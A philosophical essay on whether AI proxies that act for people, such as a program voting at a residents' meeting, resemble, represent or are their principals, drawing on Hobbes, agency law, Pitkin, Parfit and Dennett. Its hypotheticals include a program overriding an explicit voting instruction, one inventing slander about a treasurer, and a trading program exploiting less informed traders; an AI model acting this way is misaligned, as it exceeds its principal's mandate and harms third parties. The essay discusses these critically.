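# Can a computer that stands in for a person act like that person? Identity, representation and responsibility

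## Acting like, acting for and acting as a person

A proxy speaks, chooses or acts in place of a particular person, called its principal. A lawyer signs for a client, a daughter runs her father's bank account, and a shareholder who can't attend the annual meeting sends someone else to vote. Computer systems now also answer questions, bargain, shop and publish in the names of real people. Acting like someone is easily confused with acting for her or being her, so the natural test of these systems, whether they act like their principals, is less clear than it looks.

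Suppose Ruth can't attend tonight's meeting of her residents' association, which will decide whether to replace or patch the roof of their building. She tells the assistant program on her phone, which can read years of her messages, "Vote for me at tonight's meeting." She may want it to *act like* her, voting and perhaps even complaining about the treasurer as she would. She may want it to *act for* her, so that the secretary counts its vote as hers because she sent the program. Or, stretching the words, she may think of the program as herself, present at the meeting. It then *acts as* Ruth, and the vote is hers just as it would be if she had attended in person.

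Resemblance, representation and identity can each occur without the other two. An impersonator can have Ruth's voice, opinions and habit of interrupting without having the right to vote on her behalf, and a lawyer can have that right while being nothing like her. If Ruth turned up after all and voted against everything she had argued for in the last ten years, she would be acting unlike herself, but she would still be Ruth and would need nobody's permission to vote.

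The word "represent" makes the confusion worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports a distinction by the political theorist Thomas Fossen between acting for others, as elected officials do for their voters, and portraying something as something, as a picture does. A good portrait of Ruth represents her in the second sense, but it has no authority to act for her.

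*Avatars as Proxies* (Sweeney, 2023) defines a proxy as distinct from whoever it represents, and so excludes "uploads", the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Philosophers dispute whether a perfect copy of a person, such as the computer duplicate in a thought experiment by Daniel Dennett, would be that person. Even if it were not, it could still vote on that person's behalf with their permission.

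"Agent" also has two meanings. In law it means someone who acts for a principal, while in computing it usually means a system that pursues goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists capacities that make up agency in the computing sense, including representing the environment, choosing between actions, planning and learning. It attributes a little agency even to a sponge larva that swims towards the light, though the larva has no principal. A program can likewise be very good at pursuing goals without acting for anyone.

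### Author and actor

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of acting for someone in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He writes that the Latin *persona* meant a mask or an outward appearance on the stage, and that the word then came to mean anyone who represents speech and action, in courts as well as theatres. He calls someone a natural person when his words are taken as his own, and a "feigned" or artificial person when they are taken as representing the words of another. A man can also represent himself, and Hobbes cites Cicero, who bore three persons at once: his own, his adversary's and the judge's.

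Some of these artificial persons speak words that somebody else owns. Hobbes calls the speaker the *actor* and the owner of the words the *author*, and he compares this ownership to property. The right to possess a thing is dominion, and the right to do an act is authority. An actor acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person whose right it is. An agreement he makes by authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it in person, but only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further." Anyone who deals with the actor without knowing his authority does so at his own risk. If the actor merely pretends to have authority, and the other party relies on his word alone, the agreement binds the actor, "there being no author but himself."

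On Hobbes's account, Ruth is the author and the program is the actor. If she sent it to vote on the roof and it also votes to raise the annual fee, only the vote on the roof is hers. It makes no difference whether the program sounded like her. Although Hobbes's account of authority has its origins in the theatre, imitating someone doesn't give an actor authority to act for them, just as playing Caesar doesn't make an actor Caesar's deputy.

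Hobbes adds that people can represent things that can't authorise anything. A rector can act for a church, a master for a hospital, and an overseer for a bridge. The overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors, and Hobbes concludes that nobody could represent a bridge before there was a state to enforce such arrangements. Similarly, the gods of the heathen held possessions and rights through officers whom the state appointed, although an idol "is nothing" and can't authorise anything. Guardians can also act for children and people who have lost their reason, who become authors of what the guardian did only if, once they have the use of reason, they judge it reasonable. So someone who has died or is unconscious can coherently have a proxy, but the proxy's authority has to come from somebody else, and one can ask who that was and what entitled them to give it.

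Philosophers now discuss the same structure as "proxy agency". In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) describes how one person's or group's actions can, under the right conditions, count as another's having done something. When lawyers file the papers, for example, the corporation files for bankruptcy. But following another's orders does not always count as proxy agency. *Proxy Responsibility*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, gives the example of a man who kills because someone ordered him to. The article argues that calling this killing by proxy is loose talk, in part because nobody can authorise a crime. The person who gave the order may still be guilty of a great deal, but only for giving it, since no valid permission could make the killing that person's own act.

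### Permission, and permission afterwards

Lawyers have worked these ideas into rules, and their vocabulary is useful outside the courts. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) defines agency as a relationship in which, by mutual consent, one party undertakes to act on behalf of another and subject to the other's control. The party with the control is the *principal*. *Authority* is the principal's permission to act and the limits of that permission. A *mandate* is the instructions and limits that the principal gives for a particular task. Amazon v. Perplexity brought before a court the further question of whose act it is in law when software does the acting.

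An agent's authority usually extends beyond what the principal spells out. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, a set of model rules and commentary from an intergovernmental institute for private law, gives the example of an owner who appoints a manager for an apartment building. The manager may sign short leases without being told so, because that comes with the job. In general, an agent may do whatever is necessary in the circumstances to achieve the purpose of the appointment, unless the principal has ruled it out. If he goes past those limits, the contract he makes normally binds neither the principal nor himself, though he may owe damages to an outsider who had no reason to know that he lacked permission. The exception is apparent authority: if the principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent has permission, the principal can't later claim that he had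 none. The UNIDROIT rules concern contracts, but the same reasoning applies if Ruth told the whole association last month that her assistant speaks for her, and then privately forbade it to vote on money. Her neighbours could fairly hold her to tonight's vote.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. This is called *ratification*, and it gives the act the same effect as if she had authorised it from the start. In UNIDROIT's illustration, an agent pays more for some goods than his principal allowed. She receives the bill and pays it without objecting, which ratifies the purchase even if she never says so. She does have to know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. That could matter a good deal for Ruth, because a program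 can act many times in an evening and, at least under this instruction, a principal does not ratify those acts by leaving the log unopened.

Some acts can't be delegated. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent's performance of such an act is not the principal's performance. If the association's rules require members to vote in person, the program's vote won't be Ruth's, even if she approved the program and it predicts her choice perfectly.

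### Orders or judgement

None of this settles how the program should vote. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin approached that problem in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by distinguishing what people mean when they say that one party represents another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the views of representation she identified, and each highlights a different aspect of Ruth's program.

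One view of representation is formal and covers authorisation and accountability. Authorisation concerns how the representative got the position, such as whether Ruth appointed the computer. Accountability concerns what the represented can do about a representative who lets them down, such as whether Ruth can see what the computer did, demand an explanation and switch it off. Neither includes a standard for how well the representative does the job. Descriptive representation is resemblance, and it is judged by its accuracy. Symbolic representation is standing for people who accept the symbol as theirs, as a flag or a monarch does, and it is judged by their acceptance. Substantive representation is acting for people, and it is judged by whether the representative's actions serve them.

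A system trained to reproduce Ruth's answers is meant to provide descriptive representation. Pitkin denied that acting for a person is only a matter of descriptive representation, even when there is only one person to act for. Her example is a man who goes to a financial conference in place of Jones, who is hopeless with figures. Faced with a decision, Jones would panic and probably get it wrong, but the man was not sent there to do the same.

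If a representative's job isn't to imitate the principal, he must do either what she wants or what is good for her, and political theorists have argued over which since at least the eighteenth century. A *delegate* follows the expressed preferences of those who sent him, while a *trustee* follows his own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke made the trustee's case to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin argues that both sides are right about what the word "representation" means. A representative who never decides anything is only a messenger, but if he decides without regard to what the represented think, they aren't acting through him at all. She concludes that he must act in the principal's interest and be responsive to the principal's wishes. He need not consult the principal at each step, but her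 wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and she should not end up objecting to what he does in her name.

This account has a gap that matters more for programs than for members of parliament. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Political Representation* argues that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify a person's objective interests, and that she falls back on judging representatives by the reasons they give for disobeying. A human trustee shares much common experience with the people whose interests he is guessing at. A program that overrides Ruth for her own good needs some account of what is good for her, and that account would most likely come from the company that built the program.

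Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, extends Ruth's request to a whole country. Every citizen would have an AI delegate, trained to reflect her opinions, ethical intuitions and spending priorities, that would vote on each piece of legislation. She could decide how much freedom to give it and step in on any matter. Lavi insists that the delegates would not be political clones and compares them to hired lawyers, who bring expertise their clients lack. The proposal is openly speculative, and Lavi sets aside the errors and biases of current systems as problems that others must solve first. But it shows how the relations get mixed in practice, because the delegate is supposed to represent the citizen well by resembling her.

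The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that when principal and agent already have similar objectives, it is more efficient to put effort into choosing the right agent than into watching and punishing the wrong one. This argument applies only partly to a program trained on someone's past opinions. A like-minded candidate has his own reasons for wanting what the voter wants, but the program has only been matched to past opinions, and it takes evidence to show that the match will hold on new questions.

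The audience also has some power here. Wendy Salkin, another theorist in the Stanford entry, describes informal representatives who hold the position only because listeners treat them as speaking for a group. Some don't know they hold it, and some know and object. Salkin writes about groups, but the same process would work just as well with Ruth. If the neighbours take the program's remarks as hers, it has influence in her name whether or not she gave it any. Sweeney describes the opposite case. Bill can no longer get to the community council and sends John as his proxy. John represents him faithfully, but over the months the other members come to deal with John in his own right and stop connecting him with Bill. Sweeney concludes that the proxy relation is older and looser than a contract, and that it depends on mutual consent and the community's continued recognition.

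### What she wants

"Do what she wants" sounds like an instruction, but Ruth can want different things about the roof, depending on how one finds out.

If someone asks her, she says she'd prefer to patch it because patching is cheaper. This is her stated preference. If the vote were held in the hall by show of hands rather than by ballot, and her oldest friend in the building spoke up for full replacement, she would vote for replacement. This is what she would actually choose. If she spent an afternoon with the surveyor's report and a calculator, she might decide that both plans are foolish and that the association should wait for the insurance claim. This is her *reflective preference*, what she would want after informed thought.

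A program could predict any one of these perfectly and still cast a vote that conflicts with the other two. So a claim that a system "knows what its user wants" means little unless we know which one its makers measured. Questionnaires record what people say they want, while purchase and voting records show what they chose in their circumstances at the time. Nobody can look up a reflective preference, because in most cases the person has never done the reflecting.

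Familiar formulas obscure the choice. Sweeney takes from the philosopher Jason Millar the idea that the ideal proxy decision is the one the principal would make if she were in a position to make the judgement herself. This doesn't specify whether she would be deciding with the friend watching or with the surveyor's report in hand. In the first case the proxy has to predict her behaviour, and in the second it has to do something close to advising her. The roles of delegate and trustee don't match these senses of "want" neatly either. A delegate follows what the principal says. A trustee may aim at her reflective preference, but may also aim at her welfare. Welfare isn't a sense of "want", because some things are good for people who would never want them however long they thought.

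The law of authority tends to go by what Ruth says, or at least by what she shows. For the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's "manifestations" to him, that she wants him to act that way. An agent must also follow her lawful instructions. Suppose Ruth tells the program to vote for the patch, but it votes to wait for the insurance because it has correctly worked out that she would come round to this by Thursday. The program has been faithful to her reflective preference but has broken its mandate. Conversely, an agent who reasonably misreads her has authority to cast a vote that she would have hated.

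### A vote without instructions

Sweeney's account of proxies combines these ideas. She builds on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, for whom a proxy both *stands for* something and can *stand in for* it. The word "cup" stands for a cup but can't stand in for one, since nobody can drink from it. Oat milk stands in for cow's milk without standing for it. A stranger who keeps your place in a queue also stands in for you without standing for you, so if he is rude to the person behind, his rudeness doesn't count as yours. A proxy's acts count as the acts of the person represented only when both conditions hold. Ruth's program is a modest version of Sweeney's clearest machine example, an avatar that uses a growing record of someone's conversations and decisions to predict what that person would do, and acts without that person being "cognitively present".

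Even a full proxy acts for the principal only within limits. If Bill sends John to vote at the council and John also picks a fight, the vote counts as Bill's act but the fight is John's own. Problems can also arise within those limits. Suppose Bill has told John exactly which candidate to support, and the candidate pulls out, or is exposed as a fraud just before the vote when Bill is out of reach. John then has to decide whether to abstain or choose someone else. Sweeney calls this an epistemic gap, where the proxy has to act without knowing what the principal would do. Human proxies fill such gaps by using common sense to weigh the evidence. For example, someone who agreed to donate her organs might also be willing to leave her body to science, but perhaps not if she had strongly wanted a traditional funeral.

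If Ruth's program were in John's place, with a vote to cast and no instruction that fits, it might guess and pick the runner-up. Because the program stands for Ruth and stands in for her, the secretary would record a vote by Ruth, and she would be answerable for a choice that she never made and might have refused to make. Sweeney argues that more detailed instructions would help only a little, since no one can foresee every turn a meeting might take. Requiring the program to do nothing when in doubt would make it nearly useless, because doubt is so common. Doing nothing also has consequences, since an abstention can mean losing by one vote.

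How much of this follows depends on the mandate. "Vote for the patch" leaves the program no choice, and any other vote would exceed Ruth's commission in Hobbes's sense. "Vote for me" is much wider. Authority ordinarily covers whatever its purpose requires, so this instruction plausibly lets the program choose among the remaining candidates. The program can therefore have full authority and almost no knowledge. Sweeney's risk is greatest for people who give short, trusting instructions, which are also more convenient to give.

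Sweeney also moves rather quickly from claiming that the vote counts as Ruth's to claiming that Ruth is responsible for it. Ruth may have to accept the new chairman and pay her share of what he spends, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame for backing a fraud when the news broke after she had put her phone away. Sweeney supports the stronger claim by saying that people tend to look for someone to hold accountable when harm is done, and that the law already makes employers liable for what their employees do. The first is a prediction about how people will react. The second is a rule about who pays, and it doesn't apply when an employee pursues a course of his own that serves no purpose of the employer. Neither shows that the principal did wrong. Sweeney herself worries that managers might give employees avatar proxies precisely so that there is a person to blame.

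Writers on AI often use the term *responsibility gap* for a situation in which harm is done and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Sweeney thinks that a true proxy arrangement closes this gap because it specifies who must answer. She may well be right within the limits of the mandate, at least about who bears the consequences. Outside those limits, her own example counts against her. John can answer for a fight he starts, but if Ruth's program invents a story about the treasurer and reads it out to the meeting, the slander isn't part of the vote and there is nobody in John's position to answer for it.

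### Four questions

Anyone who has to judge a proxy can therefore ask about four things. *Fidelity* is how closely the proxy answers or chooses as the principal would, and measuring it requires deciding which sense of "want" to use. *Authority* concerns who permitted the proxy to act, within what limits, and whether the principal gave informed approval afterwards. *Identity* concerns whether the thing that acts is the person, a copy of her, or something else that an audience takes for her. *Responsibility* concerns who has to live with the result and who, if anyone, deserves the blame for it.

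## Dennett's computer duplicate: would a perfect copy be the person?

Suppose engineers could copy all of Ruth's memories and habits into a computer and send it to the residents' meeting. It would vote as she would, for the same reasons. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a copy would be her. *Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978), a short story, covers much of that argument. Dennett is the main character and tells the story in the first person, as if to a lecture audience.

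### The brain in Houston

The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa. The device gives off radiation that damages the brain but is apparently harmless to the rest of the body, so surgeons in Houston take out his brain and keep it alive in a vat. They fit a pair of radio transceivers at every nerve they cut, one on the brain and one on the stump in the skull, so that the brain still controls the body. The surgeons tell him to think of the radio links as a way of stretching the nerves.

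When he wakes up, he goes to look at his brain. He is a physicalist, so he believes that his thoughts happen in the vat, but he can't think "here I am, in the vat" and mean it. He names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet, and tries to work out where Dennett is. He can't be wherever Hamlet is, because if Tom and Dick swapped brains, Tom would wake up in Dick's body. But he also doesn't seem to be wherever Yorick is, since he is standing outside the vat and planning lunch. If he robbed a bank in California and Texas locked up Yorick for it, he would consider himself a free man. Perhaps, then, a person is wherever his point of view is. The operation separates body, brain and point of view, which in ordinary life are always in one place, and it is unclear which of them "I" referred to.

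The radio links fail one after another while Dennett is under Tulsa. He loses his hearing, then his voice and the use of his right hand, and then his sight. When the last link breaks, he suddenly finds himself no longer buried in Oklahoma but bodiless in Houston, though no matter has moved. It is easy to mistake such a change in point of view for a change in what exists, and for a moment he takes it as proof of an immaterial soul that travels at the speed of light, while warning that such revelations deserve suspicion.

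### The switch

Dennett sleeps for most of a year and wakes in a new body, Fortinbras, which is still connected to the vat by radio. When he visits his brain, he switches off the transmitter, which had made him collapse the first time, but nothing happens. The technicians explain that before the operation they built a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert, which reproduces the brain's whole information-processing structure and its speed. They fed Hubert the same signals as the brain and compared the outputs, which matched for weeks. Hubert is now controlling Fortinbras. A master switch chooses between the two, and Dennett finds that he can flip it in the middle of a sentence without any disruption.

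This makes it hard to believe that being Dennett depends on being made of brain tissue. Anyone who thinks he disappears when Hubert takes over has to say that he disappears halfway through a sentence, that something else finishes it, and that no friend in the room could notice.

But the switch is a weaker test than it seems. Both brains constantly receive everything Fortinbras sees and hears, and the switch only changes which one moves the body, so neither has a gap in its memory. Hubert also produces the same outputs as the brain, so Fortinbras would say "I didn't feel anything" whether Hubert were Dennett, a second person with Dennett's memories, or a machine with no experiences at all.

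Dennett worries that somebody could connect the spare brain to another body, creating two people with a claim to his name. Yorick was there first, but if Hubert had been running Fortinbras for years, Hubert would have what Dennett calls squatter's rights. Dennett feels that he would survive as long as either brain-body pair did, but he dreads the survival of both because he doesn't want to compete with another Dennett for his wife or split his professor's salary. So he has the equipment locked and carries the only switch, whose two positions are unmarked.

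At the end of the lecture, Dennett flips the switch, and the other brain takes control of his body and shouts "THANK GOD!" The two brains had begun to diverge two weeks earlier, when a tiny difference in how they took in the same signals grew until they were thinking different things. The one without control had been trapped, listening to his own voice say things he didn't mean. He assures the audience that the talk was all true, though it wasn't exactly the one he would have given.

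So the perfect match up to that point didn't guarantee a match the following week. The ending also shows that a second person could be present without the first one knowing. The drift may have created the second Dennett, in which case one man had two brains until then. Or there may have been two Dennetts all along, having the same thoughts in parallel. No output recorded before the drift could show which is true.

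### Same behaviour, same person

Concluding that a copy is the same person because it behaves identically mixes two meanings of "same". Two copies of this morning's newspaper have the same words, but they are separate objects, and burning one leaves the other intact. Philosophers call being exactly alike qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. Identical behaviour is evidence of qualitative identity, but it can't be enough for numerical identity, because two different things can behave alike. It isn't necessary either, since someone who acts out of character is still the same person.

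The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm make a similar point about twins in a passage quoted in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). Even an identical twin who was joined to you for life and had seen and experienced many of the same things could not replace you if you died.

Hubert is a harder case than the twin, who has always known that she is somebody else. Hubert has Dennett's memories, and if the technicians gave him a body, he would go home to Dennett's house and expect to find his own belongings there. These memories, more than the matching behaviour, make people think Hubert might be Dennett.

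### Parfit on surviving as two

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the most influential account of what such an inheritance consists of, and *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) builds its theory of digital replicas on that account. Parfit starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience someone had years ago, or still having a belief or desire that they had. *Connectedness* means that such connections hold, and it can be strong or weak. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Ruth at seventy may share little with Ruth at ten, but each month of her life is strongly connected to the next. Parfit calls connectedness, continuity or both "relation R" if they have the right kind of cause, and he thinks any cause is the right kind.

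Parfit's teleporter example shows what that last clause commits him to. A machine scans a traveller, destroys her body, and sends the data to another machine, which builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica has relation R to the traveller, and Parfit argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival. Suppose the machine makes mistakes. The traveller has obviously arrived if only one neuron is out of place, and obviously hasn't if none of her character or memory gets through. In some cases between these, we could know every fact about the brain and body and still have no answer to "is it her?" Parfit calls such questions empty, because answering them would be more like making a decision than finding something out.

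Branching causes a different problem. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with her memories. Identity is transitive, so if she is identical to both patients, they are identical to each other. But they are two people who will lead separate lives, so she can't be both, and there is no reason to say that she is one rather than the other. If only one half had survived, though, most people who accept brain transplants would say that she had survived. Her relation to each patient contains everything it would have contained if the other had died. Parfit concludes that she loses identity in this case without losing what matters in survival. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) reports that Parfit even finds an advantage in branching, because one successor could finish the quilt she always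 meant to finish while the other took up the scientific career she regretted not choosing.

The reply that two copies can't both be one individual is therefore correct, and Parfit accepts it. Hubert and Yorick can't both be Dennett once they are attached to separate bodies, but that doesn't mean Dennett should regard either of them as a stranger.

It is more doubtful whether he should care about a copy exactly as he cares about himself. Iglesias and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In one, a soldier faces a mission that is certain to kill him. His superiors will make a replica of him first, and he can choose which of them goes. McMahan thinks that most people would send the replica. In the other, a missile will destroy the Pentagon within a minute, and an employee has just enough time to transmit her blueprint to a replicating booth in Alaska. McMahan thinks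 that most people would rather leave a replica than nothing.

For Parfit, the soldier's choice shouldn't matter much, because someone with relation R to him survives either way. If people still prefer to send the copy, they seem to treat it as second best, which also fits the missile case. McMahan explains this by requiring physical continuity of the brain that has the mental states. Karpus and Strasser expect Parfit would call such intuitions mistaken. The evidence here is a philosopher's estimate of what people would choose, which can't show whether the preference reflects a sound principle or an understandable attachment to one's own body.

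For proxies, the practical problem is with things that can't be divided. Suppose a machine copied Ruth perfectly an hour before the meeting and both women turned up. Each remembers buying the flat and would vote the same way, but the flat has one vote. Relation R doesn't help the secretary choose between them, because both women have it to this morning's Ruth. The secretary needs another rule, such as giving the vote to whoever has the original body, or letting the two of them agree on who casts it. If they agree, the woman with the ballot paper is partly acting for the other one, with her permission, as a neighbour might. By next month they may want different things, like Dennett's two brains.

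### Whether the copy wants what she wants

A copy that isn't Ruth might still have her desires, just as two people can both want the window open. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, Ruth's desire to patch the roof is the state that arises from her worries about money, combines with her belief about tonight's vote to get her out of the house, and would weaken if she inherited money. It doesn't matter what the state is made of, so if Hubert's states are connected to each other and to his inputs and outputs in the same way as the states of Dennett's brain, Hubert has desires with the same content as Dennett's.

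The desires would still be Hubert's. Before the two drifted apart, nobody had any reason to distinguish his desires from Dennett's. Afterwards, the one without control of the body complains that the other scratches their itches, "but not the way I would have."

A copy of this kind could work out Ruth's reflective preference about the roof, which no record of her behaviour contains. Her Hubert could spend the afternoon reading the surveyor's report for her. It would get annoyed at the same page as she would and reach the same conclusion, because it would have the same functional organisation as her brain.

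Some philosophers reject functionalism because they doubt that causal organisation is enough for feeling, and wanting seems to involve feeling. What a person wants also depends partly on the body. When Dennett loses all contact with his body, he panics without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline, and while his brain is in Houston he can drink any amount without getting drunk. Hubert avoids this problem only because he receives the same bodily signals as the brain. A duplicate that had never been tired or cold would lack some of the causes of a person's wants.

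Even for a functionalist, the answer depends on whether the copy has the same organisation as the original, and matching outputs don't establish that. Ned Block showed why in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Imagine that programmers store every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person for that hour, but it would only be looking things up, and any intelligence it displayed would belong to the programmers. The table would be far too large to build, but Block only needs it to be possible in principle. If a machine that plainly has no desires can behave exactly like a person, then having desires doesn't consist in behaving that way.

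Block's table could also list everything Ruth would say about the roof, and it would predict her answers without wanting anything. Somebody who says that a model of Ruth has her preferences therefore needs evidence about how the model arrives at its answers, which a high accuracy score, such as researchers have measured for simulations of real people, doesn't provide. Block's argument doesn't prove that present language models have no desires, because they are not lookup tables and compute answers to questions that appear nowhere in their training data.

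The difference can show up in a vote. Suppose a program predicts that Ruth will choose the patch because people of her age and income usually do, while Ruth wants it because she is afraid of running out of savings. For now, the program and Ruth agree. If her sister leaves her some money next week, Ruth will no longer be afraid or want the patch, but the program will still vote for it because her age and income haven't changed. A program with a working copy of her reasons would change its vote once it was given the news.

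Dennett's narrator remarks that weeks of identical outputs "did not prove" that the technicians had copied the brain's functional structure, though they found the results encouraging. The story stipulates that Hubert has that structure, but nobody could stipulate this for the language model that researchers later trained on Dennett's writings with his consent. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) places digital representations of people on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Hubert belongs at the replication end, while a chatbot fine-tuned on someone's emails is much nearer to imitation.

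### Replicas made from data

A *digital duplicate* is a system built from a real person's data and meant to substitute for that person in at least some settings. Karpus and Strasser ask when such a system would extend the person it copies. They think a replica that reproduced someone's entire psychology would extend that person almost completely, but they consider this as far-fetched as teleportation. The more realistic case is a "zombie" replica, a philosophical term for something that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The person's likes, beliefs and outlook still determine what this replica does.

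Karpus and Strasser leave open whether psychological connectedness requires consciousness. If it doesn't, the zombie replica carries at least a "sliver" of the person, a little of what makes her who she is but not enough for her to continue existing. If it does, the replica carries nothing of her, but it can still pass slivers to conscious people who take on her views by talking to it.

They admit that a book can do that too. Someone who reads *Reasons and Persons* and sincerely adopts its outlook would carry a small part of Parfit. They see two differences between a book and a chatbot. The makers of a chatbot replica deliberately feed it as much as they can find about the person's mind, whereas a book may contain little of its author. And a book gives readers the author's own words to interpret, while a chatbot does part of the interpreting by guessing what the person would have meant and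 choosing words for it. They ask whether their conclusions are "bonkers" and accept that a reader might treat these conclusions as a reason to reject their starting point.

We can accept the conclusions without conceding much, because a sliver is so small. If books and influencers spread slivers of people, then showing that Ruth's program carries one doesn't bring it any closer to being Ruth at the meeting. Nor does it settle who is answerable for the program. Karpus and Strasser notice that the stronger the connectedness, the more inclined people may be to hold the original responsible for what a replica does, even if she never agreed to its creation. They rightly find this "rather repugnant", since it would make Ruth more answerable if a stranger secretly built an excellent copy of her than if the stranger built a bad one. They recommend that a replica disclose how strongly it is connected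 to its original, though they concede that this would be hard to measure. The measurement would also go out of date. Dennett's two brains diverged even though they received the same signals every second, and a program trained on last year's messages is already missing a year of the person's experience.

Danaher and Nyholm examine how duplicates affect a person's value. As Voinea and colleagues summarise them, people are scarce in two ways. A person is *instrumentally* scarce because she can serve only so many ends at once, and duplicates could ease that by answering students or customers while she sleeps. She is also *intrinsically* scarce because there is only one of her, which duplicates don't change. Voinea and colleagues agree, arguing that a duplicate doesn't copy her unique seat of consciousness. They imagine Eve chatting with a close friend's duplicate. Eve may enjoy the jokes, but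 she isn't chatting with her friend, who may not know what was said.

They also object that Danaher and Nyholm sometimes attribute intrinsic scarcity to being one of a kind and sometimes to having one's own subjective point of view. The distinction makes no difference for today's chatbots, but it would for Hubert, because he presumably has a point of view, and for a while it is just like Dennett's. He could remember Eve and enjoy her company, but his presence could never make it true that the original Dennett was in the room.

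Some people hope that a duplicate could let them outlive their bodies. Iglesias and colleagues examine this hope for "digital doppelgängers", by which they mean mainly language models fine-tuned on one person's words. They discuss three reasons for wanting a longer life: to go on having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to look after particular people and relationships. They assume that current and near-future language models have no experiences, so a doppelgänger can't serve the first aim, but they argue that it can partly serve the other two.

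Iglesias and colleagues give the example of a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written four-fifths of her last book. She trains a model on all her work, writes a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run the model after her death. It produces an ending that she would have endorsed. They think it right to say that she finished the novel through her doppelgänger, though the model intended nothing. Some desires, such as the wish to see Halley's Comet in old age, can be fulfilled only if someone has the experience. Others, such as wanting a book finished or a war won, are fulfilled if the thing happens, even if no one who wanted it is there to see it.

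They call the link between a person and such a model "relation D". It resembles relation R, except that the model experiences none of the memories and desires it reproduces. They tentatively rank continuity of the brain as a person's strongest reason for self-interested concern about a future being, followed by relation R and then relation D. All three come in degrees, so a close relation D might outweigh the weakened continuity of a failing brain, and the novelist could reasonably spend her last clear months training the model. To test this, they change McMahan's missile case so that the replicating booth is broken and the only working machine builds a perfect chatbot of you from everything you have ever written or said. They ask whether you would press the button for your own sake, but they aren't sure themselves, and they take no position on whether the chatbot would extend the person.

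Much of what makes the novel example persuasive is the outline and the request to the spouse. If a human ghostwriter who had never met the novelist followed the same outline at her request, the prose would be less like hers, but we would still naturally say that her book had been finished as she wished. If a publisher instead trained an equally good model without asking her and gave the book an ending she never planned, the style would be as close to hers as in the original example, but hardly anyone would say that she had finished it. In these cases, her plan and permission make the ending hers, and the resemblance in style mainly makes it better.

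Several replies focus on what the doppelgänger leaves out. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, holds that such systems will matter when they are conscious, while *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) warns that using them to achieve these aims can be self-defeating. *I Contain Multitudes* argues that a single system is unlikely to serve all the aims because they differ so much. A family heirloom, for example, needs different training and rules from a system for completing unfinished projects. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, also argue for treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts. On that approach, one would ask whether Ruth's program is good enough for a vote about a roof, which is much easier to answer than whether it could be Ruth.

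### Part of the person

There is another way for a program's act to be Ruth's own. It might be no copy at all, but a part of her.

The idea comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can extend outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. To avoid counting every library book as part of its reader's mind, they require that Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them without checking. They suggest more tentatively that he must also have consciously endorsed the information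 earlier.

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous and undated draft, extends this from memory to will. It imagines a woman whose trading program has learned from three years of her transactions and investment goals. Its trades fit her intentions so smoothly that they feel like her own. The draft calls this smoothness "semantic fluency" and argues that enough of it produces an "extended self", whose actions she experiences as continuous with her own will. It cites experiments in which people's sense of control depended on how easily they selected an action, but also findings in the other direction, for example that YouTube's autoplay and recommendations reduce users' sense of control. From these it makes a prediction, not yet tested, that with a well-personalised system the sense of control will hold steady or even rise as automation increases, and then fall.

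Critics of the extended mind object that being closely connected to something doesn't make it part of you. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but so does his coffee. Defenders can answer that the coffee doesn't store his beliefs, but a proxy has a harder time meeting the theory's conditions than a notebook does. Otto reads his notebook before he acts and trusts what he finds there without checking, whereas Ruth's program acts while she is at home asleep and not consulting it at all. The program fits the theory best when it gives Ruth suggestions at the meeting and she votes herself, but in that case she hardly needs a proxy.

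Feeling that an act is one's own is also poor evidence that it is. In the anonymous draft's own example, the trading program starts to exploit less informed traders, and the woman doesn't step in because the new trades feel like more of her own good judgement. If she still feels like the author of the trades after a change she never chose, that feeling can't show that she is.

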